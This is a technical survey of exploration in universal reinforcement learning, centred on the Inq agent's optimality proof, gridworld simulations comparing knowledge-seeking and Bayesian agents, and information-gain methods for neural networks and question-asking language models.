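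But a fixed timetable of this kind fails in other environments. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* notes that exploring with probability $1/t$ may miss features that are visible only once every $2^t$ steps, and that slower timetables may miss even rarer ones. Suppose a run of three unlocks the reward only if it begins at step 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each number is the square of the one before. From one opportunity to the next, $\ln t$ doubles, so the chance that the agent takes the opportunity falls by a factor of about eight. The chance that it takes any opportunity from step 16 onward is about 5%. At each opportunity it misses, the best policy is worth 0.729 and the agent's policy about 0.5, so the shortfall keeps returning to about 0.23.

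Simple methods such as epsilon-greedy exploration are good enough in many Markov environments, where the agent meets the same states repeatedly. Cohen and colleagues are interested in environments without such repetition and give the example of a chatbot, since a person in a conversation never returns to the same state.

Inq's exploration probability depends on how much it can still learn, not on its age. Until it takes one of the rare opportunities, it doesn't know what they offer, so its probability of exploring stays the same from one opportunity to the next.

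### Expeditions

Cohen and colleagues define an $m$-step expedition as a plan for the next $m$ steps that specifies an action for everything that could happen during them. At every step and for every length $m$, Inq computes the expedition with the highest expected information gain. KL-KSA would follow this same expedition if it maximized information gain over only the next $m$ steps.

Inq also keeps track of expeditions that began earlier. At step 100, it considers the three-step expeditions that began at steps 98, 99 and 100. Each prescribes an action for step 100, given what has happened since it began. In general, an expedition of length $m$ that began $k$ steps ago, with $k$ from 0 to $m-1$, prescribes the current action in the plan made when it began.

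If Inq didn't keep its old plans, it might put off an experiment forever, as KL-KSA can when its finite horizon moves forward at each step. Each new three-step plan might begin with two steps of waiting. But the plan made two steps ago now calls for the experiment, so keeping that plan gives Inq some chance of running the experiment.

Inq may have departed from an old plan since making it. The plan still prescribes an action, but this action can be arbitrary, because a plan's expected gain doesn't depend on its actions in situations it would never have led to. Such actions waste some exploration but don't affect the proof.

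### The probability of exploring

Inq follows the expedition of length $m$ that began $k$ steps ago with probability

$$\rho_{m,k} = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V_{\mathrm{IG}}\right\}$$

Here $V_{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information gain that Inq expected from the whole expedition when it began, and $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. If Inq selects no expedition, it takes the reward-maximizing action.

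The first term in the formula is a cap that keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. There are at most $m$ expeditions of length $m$ to consider at any step, so their total probability is at most

$$m\cdot\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} = \frac{1}{m(m+1)} = \frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{m+1}$$

Adding this up over all lengths gives $(1 - \tfrac12) + (\tfrac12 - \tfrac13) + (\tfrac13 - \tfrac14) + \ldots$, in which everything cancels except the initial 1.

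| Length $m$ | Cap for each expedition | Number of expeditions | Cap for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 3 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 1/1,100 | 10 | 1/110 |
| 100 | 1/1,010,000 | 100 | 1/10,100 |

At the first step, every expedition is new, and the caps add up to $\pi^2/6 - 1$, or about 0.645. With $\eta = 1$, every cap applies for an agent facing the lamp whose first press is worth 0.531 bits, so the agent explores with exactly this probability.

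Inq can explore often even when there is little to learn. Suppose Inq has been running for a long time, $\eta = 1$, and every expedition of three or more steps has an expected gain of 0.001 bits, while shorter ones have none. The 42 expeditions of 3 to 9 steps each have probability 0.001. Longer ones have their maximum probabilities, which add up to 0.1, so Inq explores with total probability of about 14%. A smaller $\eta$ would reduce this, and the theorem holds for any positive $\eta$.

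### Why Inq never commits to an expedition

Inq makes a new random choice at every step, so to complete a three-step expedition, it must choose that expedition three times in a row. The probability of choosing it is the same each time because it depends on the gain Inq expected at the start. This probability is capped at $1/36$, so the chance of completing the expedition this way is at most $(1/36)^3$, or 1 in 46,656. If the expected gain is 0.01 bits and $\eta = 1$, the chance is one in a million.

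These are lower bounds on how often Inq carries out the plan, since the reward-maximizing policy or another expedition may prescribe some of the same actions. Still, the method is very inefficient. Cohen and colleagues accept this because if an agent committed to long expeditions, the value of its policy would drop sharply infinitely often.

For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent committed to the three-press run of *down* has a value of at most $0.5 \times 0.729 \approx 0.365$, so its shortfall is at least 0.135 each time it begins a run. Making such runs rarer does not reduce that shortfall. Inq, by contrast, has at most a 1 in 36 chance of following this expedition at the next step, even after taking the first step. Its shortfall depends on the total probability of exploration at each step, which can tend to 0.

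Leike's counterexample for Thompson sampling also depends on the agent committing itself for a whole horizon. The agent must take two unrewarded steps to check whether a path has opened. After the first, it should turn back if the path is still closed, but its commitment makes it always take the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its shortfall is at least 0.045 each time, and this happens infinitely often with probability 1. Leike expected that drawing a new environment at every step would make Thompson sampling strongly asymptotically optimal, given strong assumptions about the discount function, but did not prove it.

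### The proof: from limited information to rare exploration

The proof starts from the fact that expected information gain equals the environments' average divergence from the mixture. If the best expedition of a given length has a small expected gain, the environments that still have substantial weight must assign nearly the same probabilities as the mixture to the results of every plan of that length.

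We can only draw conclusions about the true environment $\mu$ from this if the weight of $\mu$ does not shrink to 0. Cohen and colleagues prove that it doesn't by considering the reciprocal of the weight, $1/w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$. Suppose the bright lamp is the true one and begins with a weight of 0.5, so the reciprocal is 2. If the lamp lights, which has probability 0.9, the weight rises to 0.9 and the reciprocal falls to 1.11. If it stays dark, the weight falls to 0.1 and the reciprocal rises to 10. The average reciprocal is $0.9 \times 1.11 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2$, the same as before.

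The average of the weight's reciprocal stays the same in every class, whatever the agent does. Such a process is called a martingale, and a martingale that is never negative converges to a finite number with probability 1. The reciprocal therefore does not grow to infinity, so the weight stays above some positive number, which depends on the history and may be very small.

The central lemma shows that each exploration probability tends to 0. For a fixed length $m$, let $\rho_t$ be the probability of following the expedition of that length that begins at step $t$. Inq completes this expedition with probability at least $\rho_t^m$. The expedition's expected information gain is $V_{\mathrm{IG}}$, which is at least $\rho_t/\eta$ by the definition of $\rho_t$. Inq's expected information gain over the next $m$ steps is therefore at least $\rho_t^{m+1}/\eta$ bits. This bound ignores what Inq learns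 when it does not complete the expedition, which is valid because KL information gain is never negative.

The total information that Inq can expect to gain is at most the entropy of its prior. To avoid counting any of it twice, Cohen and colleagues divide the starting steps into $m$ groups, each containing every $m$-th step, so that the expeditions in a group do not overlap. Each group satisfies the limit, so together

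$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\rho_t^{\,m+1}\Big) \;\le\; m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$$

In the true environment, the average is at most $1/w(\mu)$ times as large, so it is also finite. The sum is therefore finite with probability 1. Since its terms are non-negative, they must tend to 0, and so $\rho_t$ tends to 0 with probability 1.

This argument also covers rare opportunities. Suppose that three-step expeditions worth 0.1 bits kept becoming available, however far apart. With $\eta = 1$, Inq would have at least a 1 in 46,656 chance of completing each one, so each opportunity would yield at least about 0.000002 bits on average. If the prior has 10 bits of entropy, there can be at most about 4.7 million separate opportunities on average under the mixture, since infinitely many would require an infinite amount of information.

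The next lemma is that the *total* exploration probability tends to 0. Each expedition's probability tends to 0, but Inq considers infinitely many expeditions, so the sum need not. The caps limit the combined probability of all expeditions of at least $M$ steps to at most $1/M$. To show that the total eventually stays below 0.01, we can take $M = 200$, which limits the long expeditions to 0.005. At most 19,900 shorter ones remain, and each has a probability that tends to 0, so their sum eventually stays below 0.005.

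### The proof: from accurate predictions to optimal value

For a fixed length $m$, the cap is a positive constant. Since $\rho_t$ tends to 0, it eventually stays below the cap and equals $\eta$ times the expected gain of the best $m$-step expedition, so this gain also tends to 0. The true environment's weight stays above a positive constant, so, as in the proof for KL-KSA, its divergence from the mixture tends to 0 for every $m$-step plan.

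If $\eta = 1$ and the true environment has a weight of 0.5, then a 0.0001 probability of beginning a ten-step expedition implies that the mixture's probability for any event in those ten steps is within 0.8 percentage points of the true probability. KL-KSA has a similar guarantee, but it has to explore all the time, while Inq explores less and less.

The final calculation uses the bounded horizon, which guarantees that for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a number $m$ such that, at every age, the next $m$ steps carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discounted weight. Once predictions over those $m$ steps are accurate enough, the policy comparison used for BayesExp between its bursts shows that the reward-maximizing policy is within $4\varepsilon$ of optimal in the true environment. Of this, $2\varepsilon$ comes from ignoring rewards after $m$ steps and $2\varepsilon$ from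 the remaining prediction errors.

Inq follows that policy except when it explores. If the total exploration probability stays below $\varepsilon'$, Inq behaves like the reward-maximizing policy for $m$ consecutive steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon')^m$. Writing $\pi^\dagger$ for Inq's policy, this gives

$$V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\mu} \;\le\; 4\varepsilon + \left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon')^m} - 1\right)$$

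With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon $m$ is 459 steps. The shortfall is at most 0.05 once the predictions are accurate enough and Inq explores on fewer than about 1 in 46,000 steps. With probability 1, both conditions hold from some time onward. The same is true for every smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$, so the shortfall tends to 0.

### What the theorem assumes

The true environment must belong to the model class. Cohen and colleagues consider this a very modest assumption when the class contains every computable environment, but they also recommend Inq's way of exploring for smaller classes, where the assumption is riskier. Suppose the class contains only the bright lamp, which lights with probability 0.9, and the dim lamp, which lights with probability 0.1, but the real lamp lights with probability 0.7. Inq can choose between a reward of 1 if the lamp lights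 and a guaranteed reward of 0.8.

As Inq presses the button, nearly all the weight goes to the bright lamp, since it fits the results far better than the dim one. Inq then has almost nothing left to learn within the class, so it explores less and less. It expects 0.9 from each press, so it keeps pressing, but it gets 0.7 on average. Its shortfall stays near 0.1 forever, and no amount of exploration would correct the error.

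The assumption can also fail for the class of all computable environments. If two copies of Inq interact, each is part of the other's environment. Because Inq is not computable, that environment may lie outside the class. This is a case of what Leike calls the grain of truth problem, which Leike solves by using a different class, large enough to contain such agents.

The prior must have finite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues make the simplicity prior slightly steeper. The proof uses finite entropy only to bound the total information gain. With the ordinary simplicity prior, the bound is infinite and the central lemma proves nothing, but this does not show that Inq would fail.

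### Horizons that grow with age

The third assumption, a bounded horizon, may be impossible to remove. The proof shows that predictions become accurate over any fixed number of steps. But an agent whose horizon grows needs accurate predictions over more and more steps, and its horizon may grow faster than the agent learns.

For example, suppose the error in Inq's predictions over the next $k$ steps is $k/(k+t)$ at age $t$. For any fixed $k$, this tends to 0 as $t$ grows, as the lemma requires. But under the discount function $1/(t(t+1))$, 99% of the remaining weight at age $t$ lies in the next $99t$ steps, and the error over that horizon is $99t/(100t) = 0.99$ at every age.

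The last part of the proof has a similar problem, because it treats any exploratory action within the horizon as if it might lose Inq all its reward. At age one million, the horizon above is 99 million steps long, so an agent that explores on one step in a million would take about 99 exploratory actions within it on average. In many environments these would reduce its reward only slightly, but the proof would need a different argument to show that.

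Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq is not strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon, and they "tenuously suspect" that no agent is, in the class of all computable environments. Leike's theorem shows that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling tends to 0 even under $1/(k(k+1))$, a discount function for which no deterministic policy is weakly optimal. A proof that strong optimality is impossible would therefore have to rely on the difference between a shortfall that tends to 0 in expectation and one that tends to 0 with probability 1.

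*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) leaves the question open. It presents a different agent, AIQI, which predicts the discounted reward that would follow each available action without modeling its environment. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, a suitable version of AIQI has a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ in the limit, with probability 1.

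With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, Kim and Lee's theorem allows random exploration on at most one step in 20,000. Because this rate never falls, AIQI keeps a fixed chance of trying any short sequence of actions, however rarely that sequence becomes useful. But exploration also keeps lowering AIQI's value, so a given version of AIQI gets close to the optimal value without converging to it. Kim and Lee also assume that AIQI's class of predictors includes a correct predictor of the rewards its own behaviour will bring.

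Randomness is again essential. Kim and Lee cite Lattimore and Hutter for the claim that no deterministic policy can guarantee a limiting shortfall below 1/4, though the argument with *up* and *down* proves this only for shortfalls below 1/8. AIQI can achieve a limiting shortfall below both figures. But Kim and Lee extend their theorem only to discount functions that fall faster than some geometric sequence, all of which have a bounded horizon.

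### No computable version and no rate of learning

Inq is not computable, and Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy can be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter proved this for deterministic policies using an environment that rewards the agent only when it departs from its policy. A small change extends the argument to random policies. Suppose there are two actions and a program can calculate the policy's probability for each. A computable environment can run that program, find an action with probability below 0.51, and give reward 1 for that action and 0 for the other.

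The policy's value in this environment is at most 0.51, while the optimal value is 1. It therefore falls short by at least 0.49 at every step, so it fails the weak criterion too. Lattimore and Hutter had left open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, although they thought it unlikely.

Inq is computable for a finite class of computable environments, and it performed similarly to BayesExp in simulated gridworlds. Cohen and colleagues think Inq may also be computable for other classes whose membership a program can decide.

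The theorem gives no rate of learning. The central lemma does limit how often Inq can have a high probability of beginning an expedition, but the limits are enormous for all but the shortest ones. With 10 bits of entropy and $\eta = 1$, the mixture's average number of steps at which this probability is 0.0005 or more is at most:

- 40 million for one-step expeditions
- about $5 \times 10^{14}$ for three-step expeditions
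- about $2 \times 10^{38}$ for ten-step expeditions

The example with a shortfall of 0.05 required accurate predictions over 459 steps. The cap for an expedition of that length is about 1 in 97 million, so the chance of completing one, as the proof counts it, is at most about 1 in $10^{3666}$. Inq may learn the same things much sooner from shorter expeditions or while collecting reward, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

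Better analysis could not turn this into a useful general bound because, as Leike points out, the usual guarantee that the time needed grows only polynomially with the required accuracy and confidence is impossible in general environments. Strong asymptotic optimality also places no limit on how badly an agent behaves at first. An agent that acts at random for $10^{100}$ steps and then switches to Inq's policy satisfies it, and so does one that destroys itself at the first step and can no longer affect its reward.

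## Simulated tests and practical approximations

The theorems about BayesExp and Inq describe behavior in the limit and put no useful bound on how long an agent takes to approach it. Simulations can show how such agents behave in their first few hundred steps, if the world is small enough for a computer to track everything the agent considers possible. Aslanides and colleagues ran what appear to be the first experiments comparing these agents. Their software, which *AIXIjs* documents in detail, runs in a web browser, and Cohen and colleagues later used it to test Inq.

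### The gridworlds

The test world is a square grid of tiles, usually 10 by 10. Each tile is empty, a wall or a dispenser. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It observes four bits, which show whether each neighbouring tile is a wall. The agent loses 1 point of reward for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. A dispenser gives 100 points with a fixed probability, 0.75 in most of the tests.

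The agent observes this world only partially. Many places look alike, and a dispenser looks like an empty tile until it gives a reward. The dispenser gives no reward a quarter of the time, so one unrewarded step onto a tile does not rule it out. If the agent gives a tile a 50% chance of being the dispenser, one unrewarded step there lowers this to 20%, and four lower it to about 0.4%.

The agents use one of two models. In the location model, the agent knows the maze and the reward probability, but not where the single dispenser is. The model class contains one environment for each possible location, so there are at most 100 environments and at most 6.6 bits to learn. The first reward reveals the location, after which the agent has nothing left to learn.

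In the tile model, the agent keeps a separate estimate for every tile, and it has to discover the walls, the number of dispensers and how often they give rewards. After $n$ unrewarded visits to a tile, it still assigns probability $1/(n+2)$ to a reward on the next visit, so it never quite finishes learning. This model has no list of weighted environments, so instead of the entropy of the weights, *AIXIjs* rescales the tiles' dispenser probabilities to add up to 1 and takes the entropy of the result. This is a rough substitute, since halving every tile's probability would leave it unchanged.

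### Planning by sampling

Exact planning considers every action and every percept at each future step. With 5 actions and 48 combinations of observation and reward, there are about $1.9 \times 10^{14}$ conceivable six-step histories. The software instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a limited number of futures, usually 600, and chooses the action with the best average result. It also updates the agent's model within each simulated future, so a plan can depend on what the agent would have learned by then.

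The search has to decide which action to simulate next. It gives each action $a$ the score

$$\frac{\hat V(a)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}}$$

Here $\hat V(a)$ is the average total utility of the futures that began with $a$, $m$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest utility possible in one step. $T$ counts all the simulations so far, $T_a$ counts those that began with $a$, and $C$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried.

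The planner usually looks only six steps ahead. With the tests' discount factor of 0.99, those six steps carry about 6% of the total discounted weight, and it would take 459 steps to cover 99%. In theory, BayesExp and Thompson sampling should commit to a policy for a full effective horizon at a time, but in the tests they commit only for the planner's horizon. The simulated agents are therefore far more short-sighted than the agents in the theorems, and the guarantees do not apply to them.

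### How much the knowledge-seeking agents explored

*AIXIjs* compares the three knowledge-seeking agents over 50 runs of 200 steps on one grid. The score is the percentage of reachable tiles the agent visited. The table gives the mean and one standard deviation.

| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

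With the location model, the score depends heavily on when the agent happens to find the dispenser, which explains the large spread. After finding it, KL-KSA values all actions equally and breaks ties at random, so it wanders and sometimes reaches new tiles. The entropy-seekers stay at the dispenser because its irregular rewards provide 0.81 bits of entropy at every step. *AIXIjs* attributes at least part of KL-KSA's lead to its wandering, so the lead is poor evidence that KL-KSA explores better on purpose. The lead is also only slightly more than twice its standard error.

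The tile model gives much clearer evidence. Under this model, finding a dispenser gives the agent no information about the other tiles, so KL-KSA keeps exploring. It visited over 90% of the grid in the first 100 steps, and its final lead over Square-KSA is more than ten times the standard error.

The gap between Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA probably comes from the planner. The search needs an upper limit $\beta$ on utility, but Shannon-KSA's utility has none, so *AIXIjs* sets the limit at 1,000 bits. For a plan that yields 2 bits of surprise per step, the first term of the score is then only 0.002. After 600 simulations spread evenly over five actions, the exploration bonus is about 0.23 for $C = 1$. The bonus far outweighs the first term, so the search spreads its simulations evenly instead of concentrating on promising plans. Square-KSA avoids this problem because its utility always lies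 between −1 and 0.

In a separate test, the grid has a noisy tile next to the agent's starting position. The tile produces random percepts from a set so large that each is less probable than anything the agent expects to find elsewhere. Both entropy-seekers went to the tile and stayed there, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored normally. The formulas predict this behaviour, and the test's designers chose the amount of noise to produce it. The dispenser in the ordinary grid is perhaps more telling, since it also kept the entropy-seekers in place, though nobody had put it there as a distraction.

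### Reward-seeking agents in the same grids

The plain Bayesian agent follows AIXI's decision rule with one of these small models. With the location model, it earned less reward on average than Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA, which do not seek reward. Those two agents seek entropy, which helps them here because the grid's only source of randomness happens to be its only source of reward. But *AIXIjs* treats the Bayesian agent's score as an upper limit for any agent with the same model and prior, and reports no satisfactory explanation for the higher scores. Increasing the Bayesian agent's simulations from 600 to 2,000 gave a similar result. A programming error seemed unlikely, since the agents' code differs only in the line that defines utility.

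The theory does not rule this result out. A Bayesian agent maximizes its average reward over all the dispenser locations it considers possible, while all 50 runs used the same location. Another agent can do better at one location if it does worse at others. The theory also assumes exact planning over the whole future, whereas these runs used sampling over six steps. Tests on many grids with randomly placed dispensers would show whether the choice of grid was responsible.

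Another experiment in *AIXIjs* shows how much the dispenser's location can matter. The experiment uses an agent that assumes the dispenser is at the first location on a fixed list until experience rules that location out. This agent clearly outperformed the Bayesian one in a grid where the dispenser always gave a reward and its location was near the start of the list. When the dispenser gave a reward with probability 0.75, the agent waited on the first tile for the whole run, because no number of missed rewards can rule a location out.

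The two publications also disagree about how the choice of model affects the Bayesian agent's reward. Aslanides and colleagues report that the agent earned significantly more with the tile model, while *AIXIjs* reports that it earned considerably less. Both describe an agent that sometimes leaves a dispenser to look for others. Aslanides and colleagues see this as a way to avoid settling too early, while *AIXIjs* treats it as a drawback of knowing less at the start. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the reward comparisons deserve less confidence than the exploration scores.

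*AIXIjs* also tests a dogmatic prior, under which the tiles next to the agent are very probably traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. An agent that waits loses only 1 point per step. The grid had no traps, but the Bayesian agent stayed in its corner for the entire run.

Thompson sampling did much worse than the Bayesian agent in the ordinary grid. In 50 runs with the location model, it never found the dispenser before step 50. It draws one location from its posterior, walks there and waits until its next draw, although four steps on a tile are enough to rule it out almost entirely. If the location is too far away for the planner's search to reach, the agent does nothing useful. A shorter horizon would reduce the waiting but put more locations out of reach.

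This ranking is the reverse of the theoretical one, since Thompson sampling is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal and AIXI is not. Part of the gap comes from how the test allots computing power. Thompson sampling plans with a single environment, so each of its simulations takes less computation than AIXI's. The gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents a horizon of ten steps and 100 milliseconds per action. Thompson sampling also did better than Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action directly and that took random actions 5% of the time in this test. Q-learning rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps.

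### Inq compared with BayesExp and Thompson sampling

Neither of these publications reports results for BayesExp. Cohen and colleagues compared BayesExp with Inq and Thompson sampling on grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 tiles. Each grid had one dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75. They averaged results over 50 runs, with 600 simulated futures per decision, a planning horizon of six steps and Inq's exploration constant $\eta$ set to 1.

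The horizon limits Inq to expeditions of at most six steps, so Inq considers no more than 21 expeditions at a time. Their probabilities can add up to at most 6/7, or about 86%.

On the smaller grid, all three agents performed about equally well. On the larger one, Inq again matched BayesExp, and both outperformed Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to the planner's short range of six steps. On a large grid, Thompson sampling more often draws a dispenser location beyond that range, and then it acts at random. Inq and BayesExp always have an incentive to go to the edge of their explored area, where the next unvisited tile is close by.

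They also point out that good exploration in a gridworld just means visiting new places, so a much simpler agent that counted its visits to each tile might do well too. The tests cannot show whether information gain helps when an agent could keep visiting new places without learning anything.

The grids also lack the situations that separate Inq from BayesExp in theory. BayesExp falls short of Inq when it has to keep checking for late changes, but the dispenser in these grids never moves, so BayesExp has no reason to check. In the location model, an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn and has also solved the reward problem, so exploring never keeps it from reward for long. The grids that Aslanides and colleagues describe also have no traps, and agents can undo every move. Because the designers built the models to fit the grids, the tests do not show what happens when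 the true environment is missing from the model class.

### Estimating information gain in larger systems

A neural network that predicts a robot's next sensor readings may have millions of parameters, and each setting of them represents a different hypothesis about the environment. No computer can store a separate probability for every setting, so systems of this size replace exact information gain with a quantity that is easier to compute.

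One approach is variational inference, which replaces the true posterior with the closest distribution of some simple form. Houthooft and colleagues used it in *VIME* (2016), where each network parameter has its own normal distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. After a new observation changes these to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, in bits, is

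$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} + \frac{\sigma'^2 + (\mu'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a parameter's mean moves from 0 to 0.5 and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, the information gain is about 0.64 bits. The agent receives the sum over all parameters as a reward, in addition to the reward from the environment. This is the same measure of learning that Cohen and colleagues use for Inq, applied to an approximate posterior. *VIME* performed significantly better than simple exploration rules in a range of simulated control tasks.

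Whereas KL-KSA works out in advance which plan will be most informative, VIME measures how much its network learned from a single step, and an ordinary reinforcement learner then makes similar behaviour more likely. By the time the learner has adjusted, the network may already have gained most of the information that behaviour offers. Loxley and Sommer (2025), in *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration*, plan ahead for predicted information gain in small worlds where the next state depends only on the current state and action. They report that their method gives reliable estimates of how these worlds work, and compare it with several methods that look only one step ahead.

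Variational estimates are also slow. *VASE* (2019) notes that VIME must compute a gradient through its network for every reward. Achiam and Sastry tried rewarding the agent for observations to which its model assigned low probability. According to *VASE*, this ran faster than VIME but did not perform as well. For many networks, the improbability of an observation depends on the network's squared prediction error, and some systems use this error as the reward.

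Rewarding prediction error brings back the problem of the noisy tile, because Shannon-KSA's utility also rewards observations that are improbable under the agent's model. Suppose a network predicts a fair coin, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. This error doesn't shrink as the network sees more tosses, so an agent rewarded for it could watch the coin forever.

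The system can avoid this by rewarding improvement in its predictions instead of prediction error. In *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016) trained networks to examine images a small block of pixels at a time. After each block, the network received a reward for how much better it could predict the whole image, along with a reward for its task, such as recognizing a digit. They found that the extra reward improved performance on the task. But computing that reward requires the complete image, which is available in training but not to an agent exploring an unknown world.

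Measuring disagreement between models requires no such access. The system trains several networks on the same data and explores where their predictions differ. This is close to exact information gain, which also depends on how much the candidate environments disagree. Suppose two networks predict the tosses of a fair coin, and one gives heads a probability of 0.4 while the other gives it 0.6. The variance of their predictions is 0.01. After many tosses, both networks predict 0.5 and the variance is 0, but the squared error of their average prediction is 0.25 throughout.

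*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) directs exploration to where a small group of networks disagrees, in a system that learns about its world before it receives its goals. It justifies the method by an older result that the variance of the networks' predictions is proportional to information gain in certain settings. The method's weakness is that it uses only a few networks to approximate a whole posterior. If all of them make the same mistake about a place the agent has never visited, their predictions agree, and the agent has no reason to go there.

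*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a result that a count-based bonus, which rewards rarely seen observations, can equal the information gain of an agent that models only how often each observation occurs. Such a bonus is harder to use in planning because the agent must predict its future counts as well as the future of its world.

A similar objective appears in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that explains perception and action as ways of reducing a quantity called free energy. In a common version, an agent values a plan by its expected information gain plus the expected log probability of its observations under a distribution describing the agent's preferred observations. If the agent prefers all observations equally, the second term is the same for every plan, so the agent chooses by information gain alone, like KL-KSA. If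 it prefers some observations to others, it adds the two terms with fixed weights, whereas Inq alternates at random between seeking information and seeking reward.

### Language models that choose questions and experiments

These methods are well suited to asking questions, because each question is an action with a small set of possible answers. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applied expected information gain to the game of 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden person or thing. At each turn, a language model lists possible solutions, and the system discards those that conflict with earlier answers and gives the rest equal weight. The model then proposes several questions and estimates how probable each answer would be for each remaining solution. The system asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

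It calculates this gain as KL-KSA would, by subtracting the average noise from the entropy of the predicted answer. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with a search for a man born in the 20th century:

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average noise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

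An entropy-seeker would rank the question about metal above the one about artists. But the model could hardly guess the answer to the metal question even if it knew who the person was, so the answer would reveal almost nothing about the person.

On average, the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over prompting the same language model to play. The rate more than doubled in over half of the set-ups and never fell. Choudhury and colleagues stress the importance of discarding solutions that contradict earlier answers. Language models, including GPT-4o, often failed to do this on their own and became confident too early. The model can add new solutions to the list at every turn, so the system can recover if the right one was missing at first. KL-KSA cannot add the true environment to its class if it is missing.

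Scientific experiments are a harder test, because their results are noisy and the possible explanations are less clear. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly chooses which biology experiment to see next. One trained model estimates the probability of a hypothesis and how a given result would change that probability. A second model simulates the results an experiment might produce if the hypothesis were true or false. The system combines the two models to find the experiment with the highest expected information gain.

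The system's choices yielded about 2.5 times as much information as those of the best language model that relied on prompting alone. The advantage was greatest on data about genetic variants and about the genes that cancer cells need to survive. On a third dataset, Tahoe, the leading methods were statistically tied. Information was measured by how much the entropy of the system's beliefs fell. Unjustified confidence also lowers entropy, so the comparison depends on how well calibrated those beliefs are.

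A language model trained to seek information directly would not need to do these calculations at every turn. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains models to imitate a Bayesian agent whose questions maximize expected information gain. When the training left out one type of task, the skill did not carry over to it. The language models appear to have learned to ask good questions only in the tasks they practised, whereas the Bayesian agent gets a new rule for asking questions whenever its model changes.

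## Exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

Discussing their theorem, Cohen and colleagues concede that an agent that ruins itself at the first step still counts as strongly asymptotically optimal. A guarantee that also covers such early losses is impossible when different environments contain different traps. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two environments. In the first, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and action $b$ leads to a trap where the reward is always 0. In the second, the two actions swap roles. An agent that cannot tell the environments apart must choose $a$ first with the same probability $p$ in both. It therefore falls into the trap with probability $1-p$ in the first environment and $p$ in the second, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more.

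Any agent can have this kind of bad luck, but an asymptotically optimal agent has a worse problem because it must keep taking such risks for as long as they are available.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* formalizes this as a theorem about events. An event is any set of complete histories, such as all those in which the agent is destroyed. It is accessible infinitely often if recognizable opportunities to cause it keep arising forever. More exactly, there must be a computable plan, a fixed number of steps and a fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, at each opportunity, following the plan for that many steps would cause the event with probability above $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the event "becomes inaccessible". When the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is *destroyed* if the event happens and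 *incapacitated* if it becomes inaccessible.

The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value stays below some number less than 1 in the long run. This rules out nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. A second version covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents such as BayesExp, but only for events whose opportunities take up a positive share of the agent's time.

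The proof rests on a "Try Everything" lemma. Take any computable plan, such as walking to the edge of a cliff and jumping, and suppose that chances to follow it keep arising but the agent carries it out only three times. Now consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the fourth jump, then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too. But the agent never jumps a fourth time, so its history is the same in both environments and its value stays below 1. Whenever it is one action away from completing the fourth jump, the best available value is 1. If this happens infinitely often, the gap between these values cannot tend to 0, which contradicts the agent's optimality.

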